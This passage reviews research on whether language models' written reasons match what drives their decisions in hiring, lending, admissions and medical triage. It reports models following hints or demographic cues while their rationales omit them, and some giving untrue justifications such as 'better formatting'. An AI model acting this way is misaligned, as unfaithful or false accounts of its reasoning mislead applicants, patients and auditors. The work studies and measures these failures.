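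These results show that the written reasoning affects the model's answer, but they are much weaker evidence that it explains the answer well. Suppose Darnell Wright's name leads a model to write "limited depth", and those words then lead it to answer "No". The reasoning would pass the three-dots test and show a large indirect effect, because it helped cause the rejection. But Wright still wouldn't know from reading it that his name had led the model to write those words.

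Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may mention the hint if given more attempts. They sampled 128 responses per question and, using those that gave the hinted answer, estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% at 16 attempts for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For hints in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. They take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that could not disclose the hint would not improve with more attempts.

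But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach 89% after 16 independent attempts, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A low mention rate can also explain the flat curves, since at a rate of 0.1%, 16 attempts raise the chance of at least one mention to only 1.6%. The test shows that the model can mention the hint, which is useful to anyone hoping to train it to do so, but an applicant usually gets only one explanation.

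The measurements also have a weakness, because the judge that looked for mentions found only 31% of the real ones, and only 36% of those it reported were real. It could still agree with human readers 80% of the time, since most of the texts contained no mention. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

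Much of the dispute is about how to read a rationale. "Rejected for limited depth" could mean that limited depth was one reason for the rejection or that it was the only reason. If something else also influenced the decision, the rationale can still be accurate on the first reading, but it is false on the second. Applicants and auditors will usually read it the second way, so for them leaving out an important influence is a failure even if the stated reason did count.

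### Do explanations help people predict decisions?

If explanations are incomplete but broadly accurate, they should help an observer predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In most tasks, the models made predictions about people, such as whether an employee would leave or a patient had heart disease.

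A second model, the predictor, saw one person's file and the tested model's answer. It then guessed how the tested model would answer for a similar person whose file differed in no more than two features. It guessed once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. If *a* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *b* its accuracy with it, the score is:

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

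The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation delivers 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of files, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations still did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models. But in all five families, the unrelated models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from sensible reasons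 that many models share, and a model can state those without reporting anything about its own computation.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

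On the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not. This is mildly reassuring, but this kind of test is poor at detecting small biases. If changing race reverses two decisions in every hundred, an explanation that never mentions race lowers the predictor's accuracy by at most two percentage points in cases where race changes. The explanation could therefore score well while omitting an influence that would matter in a discrimination case.

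Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the same score in their study of shorter reasoning and found that it fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and in its reasoning, glucose was the deciding factor. After training, raised glucose was still the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, and the score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

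An explanation can therefore be right about the factor behind one decision and still be a poor guide to the next. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' self-explanations, partly because both the answers and the explanations vary between runs. Repeated runs can at least separate the two problems, as they did here.

Explanations can help on average and still mislead when a small change reverses the decision. In the same study's discordant pairs, where the two files received different answers, predictors were 2 to 3 points less accurate about the second file when given the reasoning for the first than when given no reasoning. This was already true before the models learned to reason briefly. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk, and the model answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its reasoning for the first patient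 had played down genetic risk, so all three predictors wrongly answered "no" for the second.

### Three measures, three winners

Mention tests and prediction tests measure different properties of an explanation, so their disagreement is not surprising. But even the two deletion scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree, as they did for the engineer's file. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity. This measure applies to explanations that give each fact a number for its importance, and it checks how well those numbers predict the change in the model's output when the facts change.

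Their proof uses an abstract case with four facts, which is easier to follow as an imaginary loan. The model is certain to approve an applicant on the strength of her income, savings, job tenure and home ownership. Deleting income alone lowers the probability of approval by 60 points, deleting savings lowers it by 15, job tenure by 10 and home ownership by 5. Three explanations rank the facts differently, and the deletion scores use the top two facts in each:

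| Top two reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Savings, job tenure | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| Job tenure, home ownership | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation ranks first on one score. The first explanation gives the exact effect of deleting each fact, yet it ranks last on both deletion scores because the facts work in combination. Income matters a great deal when the other three facts are present, but with only income and savings, the chance of approval is just 5%.

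The three measures test different claims, so none of them is wrong. Which one to use depends on what the explanation is for. The first explanation is best if the applicant wants to know which single fact it would hurt her most to lose. The second is best if she wants to know which two facts would do most to keep her approval if all the others were removed.

Their proof covers explanations that select or score parts of the input, but models usually give their reasons in ordinary sentences. The 883 disputed mentions of the professor suggest that sentences leave at least as much room for interpretation. An auditor's report that a system's explanations are "80% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it also states what the number measures.

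### From quiz questions to applicants

The quiz experiments show that a model can follow a cue and write a persuasive explanation that omits it. This does not depend on the quiz format, and may even be easier when the model is judging a borderline applicant. A model that follows a bad hint on a science question has to argue for a wrong answer, and an expert may spot the weak step. A borderline CV contains real strengths and weaknesses, so a model can defend either decision with true statements.

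The mention rates do not carry over to screening and triage, because a sentence announcing a professor's opinion is much more conspicuous than a name at the top of a CV. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a cue's conspicuousness matters by giving 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some versions summarised the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from emails, Slack messages or browsing history. The information arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as a retrieved document would.

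The researchers took the answers that fit the preference and counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to make the answer fit. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. In a separate test of 11 of the models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so they had not simply missed the subtler cues.

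A name on a CV resembles the harder condition in both respects, since the model has to infer race from the name and may receive the CV as a retrieved file. This suggests that models mention names less often than quiz hints, but the inference is tentative because a tendency to please the user may work differently from an association with an applicant's name.

The prediction results are closer to screening, since most of those files describe people. But the files state traits such as race and sex outright in short, standardised descriptions, while real applications often contain only indirect signs of them.

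The interpretation of a mention rate also depends on the size of the effect. In Young's experiment, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, whereas the name effects measured in recent hiring audits are often around two percentage points or less. With an effect that small, chance causes a larger share of the discordant pairs, so even a model that always disclosed the name's influence could have a low mention rate.

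## What happens to hiring decisions and their stated reasons when only demographic cues change?

The Williams and Baker example comes from an experiment by Karvonen and Marks that measured whether a name changed the decision and whether the rationale mentioned it. They took 120 real CVs from the information technology category of an existing dataset and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each remaining CV names and pronouns signalling a Black or white man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity.

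With a plain prompt, the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was about two percentage points or less in all seven models. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job locations and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, Black candidates' interview rates were 6.6 points higher than white candidates' for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. Among four open-weight models, the gap ranged from 2 to nearly 12 points. Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin.

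The passage about diversity on Meta's page doesn't seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. A description of Palantir with a job in Texas also produced gaps in the same direction.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. On anonymised CVs, the researchers added a line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The four open-weight models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 2 to 8 points. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this is weaker evidence about race than the name swaps.

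### Does asking for reasons remove the bias?

Karvonen and Marks report that the racial bias disappeared when they asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. It came back when they added that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interview places and that the model should accept only about the top 10%. Their raw results for the two models that went through every stage are less tidy:

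| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash: share accepted | Gemini: gap favouring Black candidates | GPT-4o: share accepted | GPT-4o: gap favouring Black candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, yes or no | 80% | 0.5 points | 75% | 1.1 points |
| Meta, yes or no | 49% | 8.4 points | 59% | 6.6 points |
| Meta, with reasoning | 87% | 0.1 points | 80% | 3.8 points |
| Meta, with reasoning, selective | 47% | 7.4 points | 20% | 4.6 points |

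The summary fits Gemini well, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates when it gave reasons, and did so under all four anti-discrimination instructions.

Asking for reasons also made both models accept many more candidates. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a name has less room to change the outcome, so some of the fall in the gap may not reflect better judgement. Comparing odds, the number of acceptances per rejection, helps allow for this. With GPT-4o, the odds for Black candidates were about 1.31 times those for white candidates in the yes-or-no version, 1.27 times with reasoning, and 1.34 times with reasoning and selective hiring. By that measure, reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's preference. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.40 to almost exactly 1 with reasoning, then rose to 1.34 under selective hiring.

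The results for Claude are inconclusive because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for the yes-or-no version and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the versions with reasoning.

The bias returned in the selective version, which is probably the one for employers to worry about, because a company with 200 applicants for 10 interviews has a strong motive to automate its screening.

### The 63 flipped decisions

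Karvonen and Marks then searched for mentions of race or gender in the rationales from the settings where decisions were biased. They used a keyword search and had GPT-4o read the texts, and neither method found any mentions.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, whose explanations might have disclosed more because it had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It rejected almost every candidate under the original instruction, so they used a less selective one with 20 interview places and no demand for the top 10%. The model then accepted 39% of candidates, and its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the demographic details on 63 CVs, and none of the rationales for those CVs cited race or gender as a factor.

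None of the 63 cases included a mention of the cue, but the true mention rate could still be above zero. A model that mentioned the cue 4% of the time would have about an 8% chance of producing no mentions in 63 cases, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is a little under 5%. Some of the flips were probably noise. If the name caused only a third of them, the limit for those cases rises to about 13%, which is still far below the mention rates for written hints in Young's quiz experiment.

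The prompts may partly explain why the rationales don't mention race or gender. They told the model that race and gender must not affect the decision, so a rationale that cited either would have shown that the model broke an instruction. Testing the prompts without those instructions would show how much they suppress mentions. The standard prompt's short format also left little room for minor factors, but that is a weak explanation for Claude Sonnet 4, whose rationales for Williams and Baker were each well over a hundred words.

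### Seven models, and the cells marked "verb."

Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated pipeline on a larger set of 1,336 inputs from the same source, with one technology job at Meta. For gender, the edits mostly changed names and pronouns. For race, they changed names or added an affiliation. These are the effects that passed the statistical test and that the models seldom cited, in percentage points:

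| Model | Favouring women | Favouring Black-sounding names or affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 2.7 to 3.1 |

The ranges arise because the pipeline proposed several versions of the same test. One might swap "He/him" for "She/her" while another changes Neil to Neila. The paper lists 22 race and gender findings for hiring, but they cover only ten combinations of model and trait. The remaining hiring finding is QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers.

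The estimates from Arcuschin and colleagues could be too low or too high. They call them lower bounds because strict testing screens out borderline effects, but an effect that barely passes a strict test is also more likely to be an overestimate.

A trait marked "none reported" may still have affected decisions. In the paper's own table, many of the other cells read "verb." (verbalized), meaning that the model cited the trait too often for it to count as unstated. The caption describes these as significant effects that the model disclosed, but an appendix shows that the label covers concepts removed by either of the pipeline's two mention checks. The first check is applied to rationales for unedited files, before anyone has tested whether the concept affects decisions. The second is applied to flipped pairs, and most of its removals happen in the first round of testing.

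The breakdown for hiring covers 90 concepts in each of six models, or 540 combinations. The first check removed 80 and the second removed 274. Another 165 had no significant effect, which left 21 reported findings, not counting Grok's two. A "verb." cell therefore shows only that the model mentioned the trait, not that the trait changed its decisions.

Many concepts that models cited were ordinary hiring considerations, and some had large effects. In one test, living near the job instead of in a distant country raised acceptance by 20 points, and the model cited location in every pair where the decision flipped. In another, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and had a mention rate of 79%. So models do report some of the factors that affect their decisions, at least when a factor has a large effect and is an acceptable reason to give.

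Race and gender also have "verb." cells, which seems to contradict the zero mentions that Karvonen and Marks found. Several differences between the studies could account for this:

- Some of the pipeline's edits were blunter than a name. One put the word "male" before a job title, and another added membership of a historically Black fraternity, which a model could easily cite as community involvement.
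- The pipeline counts dismissals as mentions and its detector errs towards flagging them. One mention in either of the two rationales is also enough for the pair to count.
- The first round uses about 200 pairs, of which perhaps 10 to 40 flip. With only 10 flips, four flagged pairs are enough to remove a concept.

Claude Sonnet 4's results on gender varied with how the test edited the gender cue and how it checked the model's stated reasons. In four of six versions of the test, the model had a reported gender bias that its reasons didn't mention. In the other two, marked "verb." in the table, it was counted as mentioning gender.

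The two studies are therefore compatible. When a name is the only cue, models rarely cite race or gender, but they sometimes do. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details more than any other model in the study, and four of its six gender cells in hiring are marked "verb."

### Studies that measured decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested far more jobs but examined the stated reasons less closely. They covered 177 occupations and 29 models, 20 of which had been trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. Every CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers used regression to separate the effect of each trait from the effect of education, experience and skills.

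The 20 instruction-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. A 13% advantage means that a woman is chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times out of 100. Wang and colleagues equate this advantage to roughly one more year of education.

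Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found a larger gap with 22 models and 70 professions. Each model chose between two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then chose again with the names swapped. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. But when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the gender difference was negligible, and no single model's difference was statistically significant after correction. An employer could see a clear bias or almost none from the same model, depending on whether the software compares candidates or scores them one at a time.

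The comparison may matter because it forces the model to break ties. Castleman tested this more directly with pairs of CVs in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications, and pairs in which the candidates were equally qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. When only one qualification separated the candidates, GPT-5 did so in 83% to 90% of pairs, and most models' errors came from declining to choose. Errors on unequal pairs affected the demographic groups at similar rates. When the candidates were equal and the models had to choose, they picked white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed negligible differences. This suggests that demographic cues matter most when the qualifications don't settle the decision.

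Castleman also read some of the models' brief justifications. Some acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified and then gave an untrue reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs were formatted similarly. A recruiter with both CVs could spot a false claim about formatting more easily than a false but vague judgement like "limited depth".

The studies differ in how much they can reveal about stated reasons:

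| Study | What the model produced | What the researchers did with the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no, in some versions with reasoning | Searched for mentions of race and gender |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Reasoning and a decision | Measured how often the model cited each cue |
| Castleman | A choice and a brief justification | Read some by hand, without a mention rate |
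| Rozado | A written comparison | Extracted only the name of the chosen candidate |
| Wang and colleagues | "1" or "2" | Had none to examine |

The studies that cover the most occupations therefore provide no evidence about whether the stated reasons are faithful. Rozado's experiment produced more than 30,000 written comparisons, and counting how many cited gender would be easy and useful.

### Which groups do the models favour?

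Most of the recent effects above favour women and Black candidates. The pattern differs in the research on human employers that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, where Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more than men.

The recent pattern does not hold across all models and studies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found a gap favouring white applicants in a 2023 OpenAI model and none in a 2026 one. Roy and colleagues cite earlier audits that found racial and gender disparities in GPT-based rankings, and a large experiment in which Black men's names received lower scores and women's names received higher ones. In their own tests of four models, they found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with different castes, though another study they cite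 found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

The effect of a demographic cue also depends on the trait and the job. All 20 instruction-trained models in Wang and colleagues' study favoured women, but the effect of disability was positive in some models and negative in others. In Rozado's study, the preference for women was stronger in professions that employ more women. Castleman found that the gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

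Arcuschin and colleagues hypothesize that the recent direction of bias may come from training against discrimination that overcorrects. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing ten instruction-trained models with their versions from before that training. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after training, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large.

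Those multiples overstate the change because the earlier versions hardly responded to demographics or qualifications. The weight that models gave to qualifications also rose, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to qualifications, gender and race therefore gained only modestly in importance, and disability lost some.

A stated reason is unfaithful if it omits the effect of a demographic cue, whichever group the cue favors. If Todd Baker was denied an interview because of his name, a rationale about his CV's format is as unfaithful as one about Darnell Wright's lack of depth would be if Wright was rejected because of his name. An audit limited to harm against women or Black applicants would miss Baker's case, so the test has to measure shifts in both directions.

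### How closely do these experiments resemble real hiring?

Karvonen and Marks used real CVs, but mostly without detailed job descriptions. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job, and some candidates were unlikely applicants for it, such as an elementary school teacher. If many applicants are clearly unsuitable, fewer decisions are close enough for a name to change the outcome.

Language models wrote the CVs for Rozado's study and Castleman's main tests, and helped to write those for Wang and colleagues. Rozado acknowledges that such CVs may lack the variety of real ones, and that his candidates were unusually well matched. His test therefore resembles choosing from a final shortlist more than a first sift of several hundred applications. When Castleman repeated the accuracy test on anonymised CVs that people had posted to a Reddit forum, the models picked the stronger candidate 9 percentage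 points less often on average. Results from synthetic CVs may therefore not hold for real ones, but this test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the demographic gaps would also change.

The cues can be artificial as well. Every candidate in Wang and colleagues' study stated their race and disability status near the top of their CV, which few American applicants do. Stating a trait openly can strengthen its effect. When Rozado added a line giving each candidate's gender, the share of choices that went to women rose from 56.9% to 58.9%.

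The biggest gap is that these researchers lacked access to the products employers use. They wrote their own prompts for general-purpose models. A commercial product may add its own instructions, scoring rules and cut-offs, and a recruiter may overrule its output. Castleman suspects that many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them, but notes that business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

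Such details could easily change the result. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding Meta's details to the prompt raised Gemini's racial gap from half a point to more than eight points. An employer therefore can't tell from a laboratory result alone whether the product it uses is biased. To find out, someone would have to run matched applications through that product, using the employer's job descriptions and cut-offs, and keep the rationales it gives.

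## Does the same gap appear in lending, admissions and medical triage?

The gap in lending and admissions looks much like the one in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their pipeline on 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and again found influences that shifted decisions but seldom appeared in the rationales. The evidence in medicine is less clear, partly because most triage studies never examined the rationales.

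### Loans and university places

Both sets of files are synthetic. The researchers based the loan applications on a public dataset of loan decisions, and the student applications on a table of test scores and grades. The table below gives the unstated influences they found, in percentage points:

| What the edit signalled | Effect on loan approval | Effect on admission |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, not a man | 1.5 to 2.8 (five models) | 2.6 to 6.0 (three models) |
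| Minority race or ethnicity | 2.0 to 6.0 (two models) | 2.6 to 5.8 (four models) |
| Minority religion | 3.7 (one model) | none reported |
| Fluent English | 2.1 to 4.8 (three models) | none reported |
| Formal writing | 3.3 to 4.4 (two models) | none reported |

The 6-point effect on loans came from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants more often when the file described them as ethnic minorities. It cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped pairs. In one pair, a janitor called Andre Thompson earned $156,564 and asked to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the file described him as Caucasian, the model said the income was too high for a janitor, suggested fraud and rejected him. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to the file that described him as African American, where the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

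The reported p-value allows a rough estimate of how often the model left the influence of ethnicity out of its stated reasons. Over 1,490 files, it implies about 150 flipped pairs, with about 120 favouring the minority version and 30 favouring the other, a surplus of about 90. The model cited ethnicity in two or three pairs, which is at most about 3% of that surplus.

The same calculation gives a different result for religion. Signalling a minority religion raised Claude's approval rate by 3.7 points over 2,500 files, and in one flipped pair the model described the same debt ratio in opposite ways. The p-value implies about 355 flips, with about 93 more towards approval than away from it. At the mention rate of 12.4%, religion came up in about 44 of the flipped pairs. If all those mentions fell within the surplus, the model mentioned religion in nearly half of the cases it affected, although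 some of the mentions may have been dismissals. The pipeline classes both influences as unstated, but the model may have disclosed religion much more often than the other.

Nobody had set the pipeline to look for tone or English. The larger Gemma model cited tone in 2.4% of the pairs where changing the application's style flipped its decision. In one flipped pair, an applicant with a high income and a good credit score asks for $73,937 to take a vacation. The model rejected the casually worded version, calling the vacation a "significant red flag", but approved the formal version for the same amount and purpose. A lender might defend some preference for careful writing, but could not learn from this rationale that the model had one.

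English proficiency had an influence in four of five runs on the smaller Gemma model. But neither tone nor English proficiency had a consistent effect across the three tasks, so an auditor of lending decisions can't just check for the biases found in hiring.

In admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 4.3 points and cited gender in 10.9% of flipped pairs. In one pair, both applicants had a perfect grade average and an SAT score of 1130. The model called the score a "significant hurdle" for Christopher Taylor but wrote that it might not fully reflect Christina Taylor's potential.

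The pipeline found no unstated influences in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions because Grok mentioned applicants' backgrounds so often that the first check removed 87% of the concepts. Grok sometimes counted a background in the applicant's favour, writing that it "adds diversity value". An applicant or a regulator could at least challenge that reason. On loans, Grok wrote that demographic details were irrelevant, yet its approval rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for women than for men.

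Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce the unstated influences on its loan decisions. QwQ-32B, which had this training, showed as many as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without it.

### Triage studies that measured outcomes

Triage means ranking patients by urgency. Many US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for stable patients who probably need no tests or treatment.

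Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different sociodemographic details. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.7 million outputs, about six for each combination of case, version and model. The models recommended a level of urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessments. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that these recommendations varied by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification.

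Aljohani and colleagues audited ten open-weight models using 352 records from a children's emergency department. Each model rated a child's urgency first from the clinical notes alone, then from the same notes with one line added, such as "Language: Requires interpreter at triage". The researchers instructed the models in the prompt not to base their ratings on race, language, insurance, housing and similar details. They dropped one model from the bias tests because it gave the same rating in all five repeat runs for only 3.7% of cases.

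How often a demographic line changed the urgency rating varied widely between models. The most stable was Qwen2.5-7B after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. The line lowered its rating in 3.0% of cases and raised it in 1.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, lowered its rating in 21.3% of cases and raised it in 31.5%. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, which Google built for medicine, lowered its rating in 27.4% and raised it in 44.3%, and more than half of its ratings moved by at least two levels.

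These figures exaggerate the influence of demographics because they compare each rating with one for a file that had no extra line at all. Adding "White" changed 15.9% of the original Qwen model's ratings, and adding "English" changed 19.0%. Much of that is probably a reaction to the presence of an extra line, whatever it says. Comparing two lines of the same kind is more informative:

| Line added | Original model: lowered | Original model: raised | Retrained model: lowered | Retrained model: raised |
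|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

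The difference between Black and white children is small, but housing and language made a large difference in the original model, which tended to rate homeless children and those who needed an interpreter as more urgent. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in Omar's results, in which models gave marginalised groups higher urgency than their symptoms warranted. Emergency departments treat patients in order of urgency, so moving one child up the queue makes others wait longer.

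The extra training reduced most of these gaps to fewer than ten children out of 352. The model still reacted to new information, raising the urgency every time the researchers added an active seizure to the notes.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, made 12 versions of each of 190 emergency records, covering two sexes and six racial categories. They report each group's average urgency level, where a lower number means more urgent, but not how often individual ratings rose or fell. Five of the seven models showed significant differences by race and three by sex. GPT-4o mini had one of the widest gaps, averaging 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. When it reasoned step by step, the gap narrowed, with averages of 2.51 and 2.74.

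The study's rates of over- and under-triage compare the model's ratings with a reference label. They don't come from the demographic swaps, so they don't show which groups the model favoured. On US hospital records, for example, GPT-4o rated 11.4% of patients as more urgent than the nurse had and 31.8% as less urgent.

All three studies measured only outcomes, so they can't show whether the models' stated reasons were faithful. Aljohani's models returned only an urgency level. Lee's step-by-step prompts did produce reasoning, but the researchers analysed only the ratings, even though they present explanations as an advantage of language models over older software.

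### What happened when researchers checked medical explanations

The studies that scored explanations mostly used exam questions. Matton and colleagues applied their method to 30 medical licensing questions about patients, comparing each concept's effect on the model's answers with how often the explanations cited it. Out of a maximum of 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

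Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the explanations rarely cited them. The clearest failures involved clinical evidence. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, arrived at the emergency department alert and oriented, and then refused fluids and food. It asks how to manage her condition long term. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10), which had much smaller effects. The problem here is that the explanations omitted a legitimate factor, since a doctor would not object to a model considering mental status.

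This is weak reassurance about demographics in triage. Exam questions usually have one correct answer, so a patient's race or sex is less likely to change the answer than to change a borderline urgency rating. Matton and colleagues also deleted details in this experiment rather than replacing them, and a model might ignore the removal of "woman" but still respond to a change from "woman" to "man".

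Newer models also leave influences out of their medical explanations. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a hint naming a wrong option to 100 exam questions. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. The hint was as obvious as those in the quiz experiments, and none of the tests involved a demographic cue.

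The researchers also deleted the passages quoted in the models' reasoning, one at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. They infer from this that much of the stated reasoning did not drive the answers. That conclusion may be too strong, because an exam case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and the model can give the same answer without one of them. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones, but ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

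*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on 150 medical questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Redundant clues may also help explain this result. If any one of four symptoms would have led the model to the right diagnosis, deleting the one it cited would not change its answer.

Sometimes the explanation changes when the decision doesn't. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only patients' pronouns in about 69,000 test items and compared the reasoning GPT-4.1 wrote for each version. The reasoning was mostly similar, but the risk factors it cited, the guidelines it relied on and the order in which it considered diagnoses sometimes shifted even when the final diagnosis stayed the same. An audit that counted only flipped decisions would miss these shifts, which might lead a doctor who relied on the reasoning to order different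 tests.

*Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (2026), an audit of three consumer symptom checkers, includes an example of an explanation that conflicts with the output. One checker, Docus AI, assessed a man and a woman with the same signs of a possible heart problem but no chest pressure. Its explanation for each patient linked the symptoms to their sex, but it gave the woman the lower probability, even though the medical literature associates that pattern more with women. It also described immediate medical attention as crucial for the man and prompt evaluation as important for the woman. This is one case from an exploratory audit, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

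A model could also cite the right evidence in a triage rationale without having used it in the decision. Srirag and colleagues gave six models nurse-patient conversations in stages. Removing or moving the patient's opening complaint changed the urgency ratings, but removing later exchanges had almost no effect. The models could find the warning signs in those later exchanges when asked to, so they could have cited them as reasons. The study did not score rationales, so how often this happens is unknown.

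### When the stated risk and the recommendation disagree

An unstated influence can be a judgement about which mistakes are worse, rather than something in the patient's file. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for this by asking models about each case in two separate conversations, once for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and once for a recommendation.

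Suppose a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. Sending the patient is the better choice if the probability of an emergency, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

The threshold is about 9% if *r* is 10, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. The researchers found the threshold that best fitted each model's recommendations, given its own probabilities, and converted it into a value of *r*.

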